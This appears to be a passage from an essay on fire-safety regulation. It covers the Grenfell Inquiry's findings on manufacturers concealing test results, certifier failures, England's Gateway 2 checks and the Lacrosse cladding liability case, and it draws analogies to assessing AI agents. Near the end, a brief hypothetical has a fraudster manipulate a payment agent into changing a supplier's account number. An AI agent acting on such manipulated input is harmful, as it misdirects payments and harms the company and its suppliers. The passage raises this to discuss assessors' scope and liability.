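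### Kingspan: a test of an old product

Kingspan was the first of the manufacturers to use the wall test as a sales tool. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) uses emails and internal reports to trace how the company did this. Kingspan's K15 board was a phenolic foam, and almost all the company's witnesses accepted that it could never be of limited combustibility. It therefore could not be used on a tall building under the linear route.

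In May 2005 Kingspan tested a wall with K15 behind cement-based boards, and BRE thought the wall had met the criteria. Nobody would have used those boards on a real building. Kingspan had chosen them to represent non-combustible cladding in general and hoped BRE would extend the result to other non-combustible panels, but BRE did not. By January 2008 at the latest, Kingspan's managers knew the result covered only the wall as tested, yet the company kept promoting K15 for tall buildings in general.

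By September 2006 Kingspan had also changed the foam, using a different gas mixture to make it and putting small holes in the foil facing. The foil's manufacturer had warned that the holes could let out flammable gases. Between December 2007 and June 2008, four walls containing the new foam failed the BS 8414 test. A Kingspan employee described the first failure as a "raging inferno", and the laboratory stopped that test early because the building was in danger of catching fire. In small-scale tests, the new foam caught fire sooner than the old and gave off about twice as much heat.

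Kingspan continued to rely on the 2005 test to sell the new foam. No wall containing it received a BR 135 classification until June 2015. The company also advertised K15 as Class 0, based on tests of the foil alone, attached to a non-combustible backing. One of its own staff had called this "a bit of a cheat", but its witnesses defended it as a literal reading of the guidance, which referred to the "surface" of a composite product.

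K15 made up only about 5 per cent of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, and Kingspan did not know it was there until after the fire. K15 mattered mainly because it showed a competitor what the market would accept.

### Celotex: boards that were not in the report

Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, wanted to sell insulation for tall buildings in competition with K15. One of its employees researched the market and told senior managers in a presentation that nobody understood the BS 8414 requirements. The Inquiry thought the presentation was meant to let the managers decide whether to exploit the confusion. One of the managers denied that this was its purpose.

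In February 2014 Celotex tested its foam behind 8 mm fibre cement panels. Flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes, and the wall failed. Celotex passed a second test in May after changing the wall. It used 12 mm panels over most of the wall and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the temperature sensors and at the top of the rig. It covered these boards with thinner panels to keep the surface as even as possible. The thinner panels happened to be ruby-coloured, so the wall had a red band where Celotex had strengthened it.

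BRE's test report omitted the magnesium oxide boards from its list of components, although one of its photographs showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph. BRE kept the photograph but never corrected the list.

In August 2014 Celotex launched the foam under a new name, RS5000. It advertised the product as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height", wording it had taken from Kingspan's literature. In the small print, Celotex warned that the test result applied only to the components listed. It later relied on this disclaimer, but even a designer who copied the listed wall exactly would have built one that nobody had tested. The result did not apply to Grenfell Tower anyway, because the panels in front of the foam there contained polyethylene instead of cement.

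### Arconic: the test that customers never saw

Arconic sold the aluminium panels as Reynobond 55 PE. A fabricator could rivet them flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold them into shallow trays called cassettes, which hang on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory, CSTB, tested both forms. The riveted panels received a European Class B rating. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing too much heat. Molten plastic can collect in the folds of a cassette, which makes the fire worse.

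Arconic staff said they thought the cassette result was an anomaly, but the company did not repeat the test until 2011, when CSTB again had to stop it early. After a further small-scale test, CSTB rated the cassettes Class E.

In 2007 one of the company's marketing managers came back worried from a trade presentation where the speaker had asked who would be responsible if a building with polyethylene panels caught fire and killed 60 or 70 people. The manager suggested working out what it would cost to sell only the fire-retardant version. In 2010 a colleague wrote that the cassettes' failure to reach Class B had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". In 2011 the same colleague reported that cassettes were no longer usable in Spain, but that "we can still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive".

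In February 2014 Arconic told its sales staff that they could no longer describe any of its polyethylene panels, riveted or folded, as Class B. In April its British sales representative sent the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower a 2008 certificate that still gave the old rating, without mentioning the change.

Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking whether a product suited their building. The Inquiry partly agreed, but a designer can't consider a test result that the manufacturer has withheld. The Inquiry found that Arconic had hidden the cassette result deliberately and dishonestly. The employee who wrote the emails quoted above declined to give evidence in person, citing a French law that limits what can be disclosed to foreign proceedings. The finding therefore rests mainly on documents and on the testimony of Arconic's president, who accepted several of the central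 points.

### Why the certifiers did not catch it

Architects and building inspectors usually relied on certificates rather than looking at test data themselves. They relied especially on those of the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body. Manufacturers paid for these certificates and used them to sell their products. One Kingspan employee called a BBA certificate a "green light of acceptability".

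The BBA gave Arconic a great deal of control. It agreed to assess the panel as it left the factory, although a panel has no use in that state and can't undergo the European fire test. It accepted all of Arconic's proposed wording for the certificate. It had evidence of a Class B rating for the riveted panels, but none of a Class 0 rating for any panel with a polyethylene core. Because the guidance listed the two ratings as alternatives, the BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", without distinguishing between riveted and cassette panels. The two ratings come from different tests, and a product that achieves one doesn't necessarily achieve the other.

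The first draft of the BBA's certificate for K15 limited the foam to buildings with no storey above 18 metres. A Kingspan employee told colleagues that this would be a "disaster", and the final version replaced the limit with Kingspan's own account of the 2005 test, word for word. It also contained a statement that the boards "will not contribute to the development stages of a fire". No witness from either organisation could explain what the statement meant or what it was based on, and it stayed in the certificate for seven years.

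The BBA was supposed to review each certificate every three years. When Arconic's was due for review in October 2013, BBA staff wrote to the company at least twelve times to ask whether anything had changed, but received no useful answer. The BBA gave the review to a newcomer with no experience of cladding or fire regulations, and closed it in January 2015 with the certificate still in force. Suspending the certificate would have forced Arconic to reply or to sell without it, but the BBA did not normally suspend certificates when a company failed to respond.

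Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, also issued certificates for insulation. Its certificate for RS5000 repeated the wording of an email from Celotex, including a typing error.

The Inquiry's most serious finding about a checker was that the BRE technician who ran the Celotex tests knew about the magnesium oxide boards and left them out of the report to help the company. He denied it. The evidence against him is circumstantial but fairly strong. Celotex had sent the materials openly to BRE, the rig stood for 17 days after the test, and a camera on the technician's head recorded remarks that make little sense unless he knew. He had nothing to gain personally. The Inquiry's explanation is that BRE had gradually become too close to its clients, until "scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability".

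Fees explain only part of this. Nobody showed that the BBA renewed Arconic's certificate for fear of losing a customer, and BBA staff blamed delay and a backlog. The BBA had no fire specialist and depended on manufacturers to report their own bad results. But fees made these weaknesses hard to correct. A certifier that asks difficult questions risks losing business to one that doesn't, much as New Zealand developers could avoid a strict council by hiring a private certifier.

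One checker, the National House Building Council (NHBC), did refuse to accept the RS5000 test, because it did not represent how builders would use the product. Celotex had hidden the magnesium oxide boards from the NHBC too, but the NHBC could see that the panels were unusually thick and the gaps between them unusually small. The NHBC sells warranties on the new homes it inspects, and it may have been more careful because it would have to pay for some defects itself. But this is only one example, and the NHBC had already had a bad experience with K15 after builders used it widely on tall buildings.

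### Guidance in place of the law

B4(1) was supposed to guard against this. Whatever the ratings and certificates, a designer still had to ask whether the finished wall would adequately resist the spread of fire, but few people seem to have done so. The Inquiry was struck by how many construction professionals treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of what the law required. It thought this was bound to happen when the government wrote guidance in prescriptive language without clearly warning that it was not definitive. Many professionals disliked the broad wording of the functional requirements and wanted to be told what to do, and many were not competent to use that wording to choose materials.

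The council's building inspectors should have caught the mistake. They had to approve the plans before work began and could reject any that broke the regulations, but they let these through.

Excessive faith in the guidance is only part of the explanation. Approved Document B clearly restricted insulation on tall buildings to materials of limited combustibility, and neither the Celotex nor the Kingspan foam qualified. A design team that followed the linear route would have rejected both. Some of the people involved seem to have treated the guidance as law without reading it closely, or to have assumed that a certified product must comply with it.

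### Would a ban have been better?

In paragraph 113.10 of its report, the Inquiry concludes that functional requirements are not in themselves an unsatisfactory way to regulate. It blames the guidance and tests that were supposed to support them. It wants the government to rewrite Approved Document B completely, review it at least once a year, and draft it conservatively enough that people who follow it can be highly confident of meeting the law. It also wants the guidance to make clear that following it does not guarantee compliance.

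The alternative is to ban combustible materials in the external walls of tall blocks of flats. A ban would have excluded the polyethylene panels and both kinds of foam. No designer would have had to decide what "adequately" meant, and no manufacturer could have passed off a test of one wall as approval for another. An inspector would still have needed to know what was in a panel, but a laboratory can test whether a small piece of plastic burns without building a wall. The Inquiry's reasoning supports part of this case, since the Inquiry says that unless every material in the wall is non-combustible, the cladding destroys the separation between flats on which the advice to stay put depends.

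Arconic's behaviour is also evidence that firm limits work. Spanish law required a European rating that the cassettes could not achieve, and the company accepted that it could not use them in Spain. The English guidance mentioned the same rating but let suppliers rely on Class 0 instead.

The restriction on insulation was already close to a ban, and it did not keep foam off Grenfell Tower. This is weaker evidence against a ban than it looks, because the restriction was only guidance and allowed an alternative route through BS 8414, which Kingspan and Celotex used to get around it. A legal ban with no alternative route would have left them without a market on tall buildings. Inspectors would still have had to enforce it, however, and those at Grenfell Tower missed errors that were already against the rules.

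A ban also does nothing about missing cavity barriers, poor alarms or a single crowded staircase, and it doesn't protect people in a building just below the height limit. It rules out walls that would be safe despite containing some combustible material. Foam became popular partly because energy rules required better insulation, so a ban would have made those rules harder to meet.

A properly enforced ban would probably have prevented the disaster, and the Inquiry's conclusion does not show otherwise. A prescriptive rule was the better choice for this hazard because whether a material burns is stable and cheap to measure, while the behaviour of a whole wall in a fire is expensive to test and hard to predict. This argument applies to the detailed rules underneath B4(1). It gives no reason to abolish the general duty, which would also cover a dangerous wall made from materials that no ban had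 mentioned. The wall at Grenfell Tower broke B4(1), but designers and inspectors lacked a plain rule that would have made the breach obvious before anyone ordered the panels. In 2018 the government introduced a ban for new tall blocks of flats and kept B4(1).

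## England after Grenfell: the cost of checking designs

On 17 May 2018 Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a review of building regulations that ministers had commissioned after the Grenfell Tower fire. She wanted the law to set outcomes and make builders prove that they had met them. On the same day the housing secretary promised to consult on banning combustible cladding, though Hackitt thought that kind of fix would not solve the problem. England later adopted both the ban and Hackitt's approach.

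### Two answers to one fire

In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) called for a "truly outcomes-based" system with "real teeth". She argued that detailed rules work poorly for complex buildings, especially while materials and methods keep changing. She also thought such rules stop builders from taking responsibility, because people who follow guidance blindly don't ask whether the building is safe. She preferred the principle behind British workplace law, which since the 1970s has made whoever creates a risk responsible for managing it.

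Dame Judith Hackitt said in the press release *‘Radical reform’ of building regulatory system needed, finds Dame Judith Hackitt* (2018) that adding prescription or prohibiting certain practices "will not address the root causes". Those causes included firms that put speed and cost first, confusion over who was responsible for what, and penalties too small to deter anyone.

England already regulated the spread of fire by outcome, through functional requirement B4(1). The bigger change in Hackitt's plan was to require named people to satisfy a regulator at set points, with serious penalties for cheating.

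The government's case for a ban was simpler. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Government Response to the Consultation on Banning the Use of Combustible Materials* (2018) explains that many people were concerned that no statute explicitly banned combustible cladding, and that the large-scale wall test, BS 8414, was a less straightforward way to comply than a ban. Of 460 responses to the consultation, 69 per cent supported a ban and 24 per cent opposed one. Some respondents cited Hackitt and asked for outcome-based rules instead of prescriptive ones. Others objected that designers would have no outcome-based way to comply without BS 8414. Several expected costs to rise by 10 to 30 per cent, while others expected little effect.

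The ban took effect on 21 December 2018, according to Taylor Wessing's *Combustible cladding new regulations confirm ban* (2018). It applies to blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing at least 18 metres high, including existing buildings that undergo major alterations. Materials in the external wall must be in one of the top two European fire classes, A1 or A2, and an A2 material must also give off little smoke and no burning droplets. The rule covers the whole thickness of the wall, so it clearly includes the core of a panel. The ban exempts components with no readily available non-combustible version.

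Respondents pointed out that the 18-metre threshold came mainly from the reach of old firefighting equipment, and that it encourages developers to build to 17.96 metres, much as a £500 approval limit encourages payments of £490.

The ban is in regulation 7(2) of the Building Regulations, and Gowling WLG's *Ban on combustible materials in buildings* notes that B4 still applies alongside it. The designer of a tall block of flats must therefore use permitted materials and show that the finished wall adequately resists fire. Hackitt's argument against prescription is about complex systems, so it is weaker against a limit on the fire class of a single material.

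### Gateway 2

Parliament enacted most of Hackitt's framework in the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act set up the Building Safety Regulator, which checks designs for "higher-risk" buildings, mostly tall blocks of flats. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks their work, a choice New Zealand developers had in the 1990s.

The developer has to pass three checkpoints, which Hackitt described in plain terms to a Lords committee in July 2025, in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025):

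1. At Gateway 1, the developer explains what it plans to build. This is part of planning permission, which the local planning authority decides after consulting the regulator.
2. At Gateway 2, it presents the design and shows that it has thought through fire and structural safety. Work may not start until the regulator accepts this evidence.
3. At Gateway 3, it demonstrates that it built what it said it would, or explains why any changes are still safe. Residents may not move in before approval.

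Gateway 2 also applies to refurbishment, the kind of work that put combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower. For each application, a building inspector, a fire engineer, a structural engineer and other specialists judge whether the design meets the regulations. By law, they have 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one.

### How long the checks took

On average, the regulator has always taken far longer than these limits allow. The table gives the median time to approval and the share of decisions that were approvals. The August 2025 figures come from Housing Today (2026), and the later ones come from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) and its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

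| Kind of work | Legal limit | August 2025 | April–June 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 43 weeks, 39% | 22 weeks, 89% | 20 weeks, 95% |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 43 weeks, 47% | 35 weeks, 85% | 32 weeks, 93% |
| Internal works | 8 weeks | no separate figure | 28 weeks, 73% | 30 weeks, 91% |

The improvement is large, but these figures overstate it. The 22-week figure appears to leave out "complex" new buildings, which the regulator now tracks separately and which had a median of 32 weeks in spring 2026.

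The approval rates also exclude applications that the regulator rejected as invalid or that the applicant withdrew. In April to June 2026 there were 299 of these for internal works, compared with 517 new applications. The regulator decided another 237 and approved about 173 of them. Including the invalid and withdrawn applications lowers the approval rate from 73 per cent to about 32 per cent (173 of 536). For new buildings, it lowers the rate from 89 per cent to 61 per cent (33 of 54). Some of those applicants presumably corrected their paperwork and applied again, but each attempt took time.

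The checking also took a lot of people. Over the same three months, 152 of the regulator's staff and 493 outsiders worked on applications. The outsiders included 222 building inspectors, 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. About 343 people worked in an average week, and 729 Gateway 2 applications left the system over the twelve weeks. This comes to between five and six person-weeks per application, including the ones sent back. The regulator's true figure is probably lower, because many of the outsiders worked part-time and some of the work was for Gateway 3. But it excludes the time applicants' engineers and consultants spent preparing the evidence, which nobody seems to have added up.

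### Why applications got stuck

Many applications were poor. *The Building Safety Regulator* (Westminster Brief, 2026), a transcript of a Lords speech by the committee's chair, gives examples that the regulator had reported. Some applicants could not show how they had designed the building to avoid collapse. Others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits instead of extracting it. Hackitt, who had seen some of the applications, told the committee that the missing material was often "pretty basic stuff".

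The construction industry's usual "design and build" contracts made this worse. Under these contracts, the contractor works out much of the design during construction, so there may be no finished design to check at Gateway 2. Hackitt regarded designing during construction as a fundamental problem, because it was also how firms had made changes that nobody recorded.

Applicants also complained, with reason, that they often didn't know what evidence the regulator wanted. Developers reported that different teams gave contradictory answers on similar projects. In October, Andy Roe, the chair of the regulator's new board, acknowledged to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that there had not been enough guidance (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The committee concluded that the regulator had "overcorrected" for the old habit of designing during construction by demanding too much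 detail before work could start.

Experts were also in short supply. Under the original system, only the most highly qualified building inspectors, known as class 3, could assess these applications. Roe put their number at about 650, of whom some 200 were in management. The regulator borrowed inspectors and engineers from councils, private firms and other bodies, where they had other work. It allowed itself six weeks to assemble each team, which used up half the legal time limit for a new building before anyone had read the design. Setting a deadline does not supply the people needed to meet it, whether they are checking building designs or testing AI models before release.

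Finally, the system covered so much that the checks themselves could leave people in danger. Charlie Pugsley, the regulator's chief executive, gave the example of a dangerous building that needs a shared fire alarm to warn residents while they wait for repairs. Installing the alarm required Gateway 2 approval and could be delayed for a long time. Ministers have since consulted on lighter checks for work inside single flats and for small jobs such as replacing fire doors.

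### Performance standards or a new regulator?

Developers could reasonably blame the wait on the outcome-based rules, since a regulator that had only to compare drawings with a list could presumably work faster. But the median for new buildings fell by more than half in about fifteen months without any switch to prescriptive rules. Three changes in how the regulator worked seem to have mattered:

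- In the summer of 2025 it set up an "innovation unit" for new buildings, with inspectors and fire engineers under its own control, so it no longer had to assemble a borrowed team for each application.
- That autumn it began sending other applications to large engineering firms in batches of 20 to 40.
- It worked with industry on guidance about what a good application contains. In June 2026 it published more, setting out the level of detail it expected and the most common shortfalls.

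Roe said that the first two changes were "not about safety at all", only about running the operation better. They overlapped with the new guidance, so their effects can't be separated exactly. But the regulator at first sent only new buildings to the innovation unit. By August 2026, the median time for new buildings had fallen from 43 weeks to 22, while the median for external repairs had fallen from 43 to 33. This suggests that the unit made a difference, although the repairs queue also contained more old cases, which pushed up its median.

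Roughly half of the original wait seems to have come from a new regulator with a bad operating model. A prescriptive code would not have prevented the wait, because someone would still have had to check the drawings for errors such as smoke blowing into a fire exit, which is a mistake under any code.

Performance standards probably account for some of the rest. Roe sat in on the expert teams and noticed that two good structural engineers will reach the same outcome by different routes, "a bit like lawyers". Some of the inconsistency developers complained about was honest professional disagreement. More staff won't remove it, so the regulator planned to appoint senior specialists to settle disputes. Performance standards also require people who can judge an unfamiliar design, and they are scarcer than people who can compare a wall with a list of permitted materials.

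The guidance helped with this by being more specific about evidence. The regulator reports that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster than poor ones. It can tell applicants which calculations and drawings to send without telling them how to design the building. A performance standard may therefore work better with fairly prescriptive rules about how to prove compliance. Hackitt was wary of the word "prescription" when peers suggested something similar, but she agreed that more guidance would help. She also wondered why developers did not use more standard designs, which they could get approved once and build many times. Standard designs would cut the burden further, much as a deemed-to-comply solution does.

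Another remedy is to approve a design in stages, starting with the foundations and approving the above-ground structure once its detailed design is ready. Hackitt supports this as long as developers don't leave the difficult questions until Gateway 3, when the building is finished and mistakes are expensive to fix.

Judith Hackitt predicted in her 2018 report that more rigour at the start would speed up housebuilding. For tall buildings, that was wrong for the first few years. She now points out that the roughly 30,000 homes held at Gateway 2 were a small fraction of the government's target of 1.5 million, as CIBSE Journal's *BSR ‘not to blame for housebuilding delays’* reports. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the regulator for the whole housing shortage, but it doesn't show that the extra rigour sped up building.

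It is too early to know how much England is benefiting from these checks, because by November 2026 no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had reached final assessment at Gateway 3. Roe did give one sign that strict checking is needed when he said that about half of 34 recently built blocks in the system were unsafe. The regulator had inherited these cases after the firms originally checking them stopped trading, so they may well be worse than average. The published figures don't show why the approval rate is rising. Applicants may have improved, or the regulator may have become easier to satisfy while under pressure to get homes built.

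### Registering fire engineers

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that every Gateway 2 application include a fire safety strategy by a registered fire engineer, who would review it at Gateway 3. The strategy would have to allow for residents who need more time or help to get out. The Inquiry thought that only a qualified engineer could calculate how quickly a fire would spread and how long an evacuation would take, because every building is different.

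No such register exists yet. The Inquiry therefore also asked the government to protect the profession in law, set up an independent body to regulate it, and urgently increase places on master's courses. The government accepted these recommendations. A panel has written a statement of what a competent fire engineer should know, and 35 universities and colleges have adopted it, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

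The remaining changes are scheduled to take years. *Progress report May 2026* (2026), the government's timetable, schedules a consultation on regulating the profession for the last three months of 2026, new courses for 2027, and legislation between 2027 and 2029. The duty to submit a fire safety strategy would enter the regulations in 2029 at the earliest. Requiring a registered engineer to write the strategy would depend on whether there were enough registered engineers.

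Waiting is reasonable because, if the duty came first, developers would compete with the regulator for the same few experts, and the queue at Gateway 2 would probably grow again. But until the register exists, the regulator has to judge fire strategies from people whose competence no statutory body has certified.

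## The Lacrosse fire in Melbourne: liability for engineers' judgement

In England, a public regulator now checks the design of a tall block of flats before construction. The Australian state of Victoria has let developers use private building surveyors for this since the 1990s. State regulators rarely examined the surveyors' work, so the main risk for a surveyor or engineer who judged badly was a lawsuit. The Australian Institute of Architects' *Summary of the Lacrosse Decision* describes the Lacrosse tower case in Melbourne as the first major Australian ruling on who is liable for combustible cladding.

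### A wall that nobody assessed

At about midnight on 24 November 2014, a resident on the eighth floor of the 21-storey tower smoked on his balcony and left the cigarette butt in a plastic food container. A smoke detector went off at 2.23 a.m. By the time firefighters arrived six minutes later, the fire had climbed to level 14, and in another six minutes it reached the roof. The sprinklers worked exceptionally well, and all 400 or so occupants got out unhurt. The outside walls had about 4,000 square metres of aluminium panels with a 3 mm polyethylene core, much like those on Grenfell Tower.

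In *Owners Corporation No 1 v LU Simon Builders*, the state's civil tribunal reconstructed how the panels came to be installed (VCAT 2019). The building code required a tower to have elements that avoided the spread of fire "to the degree necessary". A designer could follow the deemed-to-comply rules, which required a tall block to have non-combustible external walls, or propose an alternative solution. In practice, a fire engineer would write a report arguing for the alternative, and the surveyor would decide whether to accept it. By law, the surveyor could issue a building permit only if satisfied that the work would comply.

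At Lacrosse, the surveying firm Gardner Group listed the points where the design departed from the prescriptive rules. The fire engineering firm, Thomas Nicolas, based its design brief on that list, which did not include the cladding. Its director told the tribunal that he had meant to review only the departures. The surveyor thought the cladding panels complied with the rules. So nobody proposed them as an alternative solution or analysed how they would behave in a fire.

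The fire engineer's reports did not mention the composite panels. Every version from 2008 to 2011 described the outside walls as precast panels, although VCAT inferred that the engineer knew about the composite panels by April 2008. He repeated the description in an application to the fire brigade, which copied it into its own report and attached drawings that showed the composite panels. His report also said that balconies of non-combustible construction generally needed no sprinklers. None of the other consultants asked why the reports omitted the cladding.

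### How the surveyor read the recipe

The surveyor relied on clause C1.12(f), an exception for "bonded laminated materials". It allowed such a material in a non-combustible wall if:

- each laminate was non-combustible
- each layer of adhesive was no more than 1 mm thick, and all of them together no more than 2 mm
- the whole product scored well enough in a test of flame spread and smoke.

He counted the two aluminium sheets as the laminates and the glue as the adhesive, so on his reading the clause set no limit on the polyethylene between the sheets. The judge called that "untenable", because a clause that capped the glue at 2 mm could hardly have been intended to exempt a much thicker layer of highly combustible plastic. The judge held that the polyethylene was also a laminate and that the panels therefore did not comply with the clause.

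English guidance on surface ratings left the core of a panel unregulated. Australia's prescriptive rules covered it, at least on VCAT's reading, but the surveyor still approved the panels. Under cross-examination he agreed that in 2010 and 2011 he had not known that polyethylene was highly combustible, or that it was a plastic. His firm had a copy of the national fire engineering guidelines, which included a table of how much heat various materials give off. The test certificate he cited named a different plastic, polyurethane. The judge thought him honest but found his account of how he had checked the panels unconvincing.

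The architects, Elenberg Fraser, had specified cladding "indicative to Alucobond", a brand that came in several versions, some much less combustible than others. The builder, LU Simon, offered another brand, Alucobest. An architect approved the colour of the sample and asked whether the panel met "the warranty and other requirements of the specification". The builder confirmed a 15-year warranty, and the architect signed the form the same day. VCAT found that no panel with a polyethylene core complied with the code, so the change of brand did not decide the case.

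### What each firm had promised

The developer had hired all three consultants and then transferred their contracts to the builder, LU Simon, so the consultants owed their duties to LU Simon. Each contract required the skill of a consultant who regularly did that kind of work. This is the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and it does not make a professional liable for every bad result.

The contracts also set out specific tasks. Gardner Group had to review the design against the code and approve the final fire engineering report. Elenberg Fraser, the head design consultant, had to coordinate everyone's work. Thomas Nicolas had to carry out a "full engineering assessment" under the national guidelines, and VCAT rejected its argument that this did not extend to spotting combustible panels on the outside walls.

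LU Simon had to pay the owners even though VCAT found that it had not been negligent. Victorian law makes a builder of homes guarantee that the materials are suitable and the work complies with the law, and LU Simon had broken these guarantees, however careful it had been. Carter Newell's *Building consultants largely unsuccessful in Lacrosse appeal* gives some of the reasons why it was not negligent: the builder had not put the panels in the design, did not know they were a fire risk, and relied on its consultants. It could therefore recover nearly all the money from the consultants.

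VCAT first awarded the owners A$5,748,233 and divided it as follows. (The fees exclude sales tax, and the amounts are the percentages applied to that first award.)

| Party | Fee | Share | Amount | Main failings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Nicolas, fire engineer | A$33,500 | 39% | A$2.24 million | Made no full assessment and gave no warning about the panels |
| Gardner Group, surveyor | A$80,152 | 33% | A$1.90 million | Approved the panels and missed the gap in the fire report |
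| Elenberg Fraser, architect | A$2.66 million | 25% | A$1.44 million | Specified panels that broke the code and approved the sample |
| The smoker | none | 3% | A$0.17 million | Left the cigarette smouldering |

Nobody sought judgment against the smoker, so the builder had to cover the smoker's share. Claims for at least another A$6.8 million, mostly for replacing the cladding, were still open. Hill reports in *Builders still exempt from cladding bills* that in April 2019 VCAT ordered the consultants to pay the builder's legal fees and all the interest on the owners' repair loan.

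The fire engineer's share of the first award was about 67 times its fee. The prospect of owing that much doesn't seem to have made the engineer as careful as it should have, perhaps because none of the consultants thought they were taking a risk.

### Why common practice was not enough

Gardner Group's best argument was that other surveyors would have done the same. Under section 59 of Victoria's Wrongs Act, professionals are not negligent if they acted in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners widely accepted as competent. Gardner Group called three other surveyors as expert witnesses, and its own staff had approved similar panels on other projects. It also suggested that most surveyors in Victoria may not have known how dangerous the panels were.

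That may well be true, but the section has an exception for opinions that the court considers unreasonable, and VCAT held that the exception applied to the surveyors' reading of C1.12(f). VCAT was also unimpressed by their evidence on a second clause, about wall finishes, because they said the industry commonly read it to cover such panels but gave no real analysis of why.

Better information had been available for years. The makers of Alucobond launched a fire-retardant range in 1979 and later developed a non-combustible panel. In 2000 an Australian research programme published a report on how combustible cladding carries fire up tall buildings. Without the exception, professionals could have been excused for a mistake because their whole profession made it. The drawback of the exception is that practitioners who do what everyone else does can't be sure they're safe from a claim.

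The consultants appealed on 25 grounds. On 26 March 2021 the Court of Appeal refused to hear 24 of them, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Consultants in construction industry remain in the line of fire*. The remaining ground was a minor point raised by the surveyor. Wotton + Kearney's *Tanah Merah Vic Pty Ltd & Ors v Owners Corporation No 1* confirms that the percentages of liability did not change. VCAT had warned that many of its findings depended on the particular contracts in this case, so another court could divide the blame for a similar fire quite differently.

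### What Shergold and Weir found

Australia's building ministers had already commissioned a wider review, partly in response to Grenfell. Shergold and Weir (2018), in *Building Confidence*, reported that the paperwork for alternative solutions, which the code now calls performance solutions, was generally poor. It often omitted the requirement the design had to meet and the method used to assess it. The person who wrote the solution commonly relied on their own "expert judgement" that it complied, then certified it themselves.

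When a builder had departed from the prescriptive rules by mistake, an engineer sometimes wrote an alternative solution afterwards to justify the result. One consultant described seeing many fire engineering solutions "developed in the days leading up to the issue of an Occupancy permit". At the time of the review, people were using the same method to argue for leaving combustible cladding on buildings.

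Other designs were sound when the engineer wrote them but out of date by the time anyone built them. A fire engineer might finish a report early in the project, assuming the cladding would comply with the code. Someone would later choose a combustible product, and nobody would consult the engineer again.

Only one of Australia's eight states and territories required an outside expert to review any part of a design. In most, a surveyor who relied in good faith on an engineer's certificate was immune from liability, and so had little reason to examine the engineer's work. Most also placed no express limits on who could prepare an alternative solution. Shergold and Weir found only two jurisdictions that had ever suspended or cancelled a private surveyor's registration.

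These findings come from 55 meetings, a dozen written submissions and earlier reviews, so they can't show how common each fault was. But the Lacrosse evidence, which VCAT tested under cross-examination, closely matches them. Shergold and Weir recommended registering everyone with a key role, including fire engineers, and requiring independent review of the riskier designs (the next section covers how such reviews work).

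### Registration and a new duty of care

New South Wales went furthest. Under its Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020, only registered practitioners may declare that the main elements of an apartment building, and any alternative solution, comply with the code. This rule took effect in July 2021, and two years later the state extended it to other buildings where people sleep, such as aged care homes. The Act also lets owners sue anyone whose careless building work causes defects, even without a contract between them. In December 2024 the High Court ruled in *Pafburn v Owners Strata Plan 84674* that developers and head builders sued in this way can't reduce what they owe by blaming their subcontractors and consultants. A builder in LU Simon's position could still pursue the consultants, but the builder, rather than the owners, would bear the loss if one of them couldn't pay.

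In 2021, Victoria began phasing in registration for professional engineers in five fields, including fire safety. The requirement exempts work that only follows a prescriptive standard, so it covers work where an engineer has discretion. But Victoria had registered fire engineers who worked on buildings since the 1990s, and this did not prevent the panels from being installed on Lacrosse. In July 2025, the state replaced its building regulator with the Building and Plumbing Commission, and legislation that year provided for orders requiring builders to fix defects after residents have moved in.

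Since July 2021 the national code has also required anyone proposing an alternative solution to agree a design brief with the people affected, analyse the design, compare the results with criteria set in the brief, and write it all up. A fire engineer writing for the Australian Building Codes Board linked this requirement to Shergold and Weir's recommendations. The requirement would have helped at Lacrosse only if somebody had recognised that the cladding needed an alternative solution. The Australian Treasury found that certifiers' decisions still varied from state to state in 2026.

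### Can liability keep discretion honest?

In the Lacrosse ruling, VCAT assigned responsibility precisely, identifying which firm had failed at which task and giving each a percentage. But the case took 22 days of hearings and 91 volumes of documents, and the appeal ended more than six years after the fire. The owners received money for a wall that had already burned. If people had died, an equally precise ruling could have come just as late.

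Liability also depends on defendants being able to pay. When Australian states introduced private surveyors, the model law paired compulsory insurance with proportionate liability, the rule New Zealand now proposes. Owners need the insurance because a small engineering firm is unlikely to have A$2 million of its own. After the ruling, the lawyers Jones and Chaddha expected further effects on premiums, which were already rising. By mid-2019, as the danger of combustible cladding became obvious, insurers were excluding it from surveyors' policies, and both Victoria and New South Wales let surveyors work with those exclusions.

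People who assess AI agents are in a weaker position on each of these points. No general rule requires them to carry insurance. The EU's AI Act requires insurance for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, but most agents don't need such a certificate. An assessor's duties usually come from a contract with the developer or the company using the agent, and courts have hardly begun to consider whether an assessor has a duty to other people the agent harms.

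Suppose an assessor tests the payment agent from the first section and reports that it rarely pays the wrong supplier. The company then lets the agent edit the supplier database, and a fraudster gets it to change an account number. The assessor would say that the report covered only the earlier version, much as the fire engineer said that his report covered only the listed departures. A court would have to look at what the assessor had agreed to examine. A contract could settle this by naming the model, tools and permissions, and saying who must tell the assessor when one of them changes.

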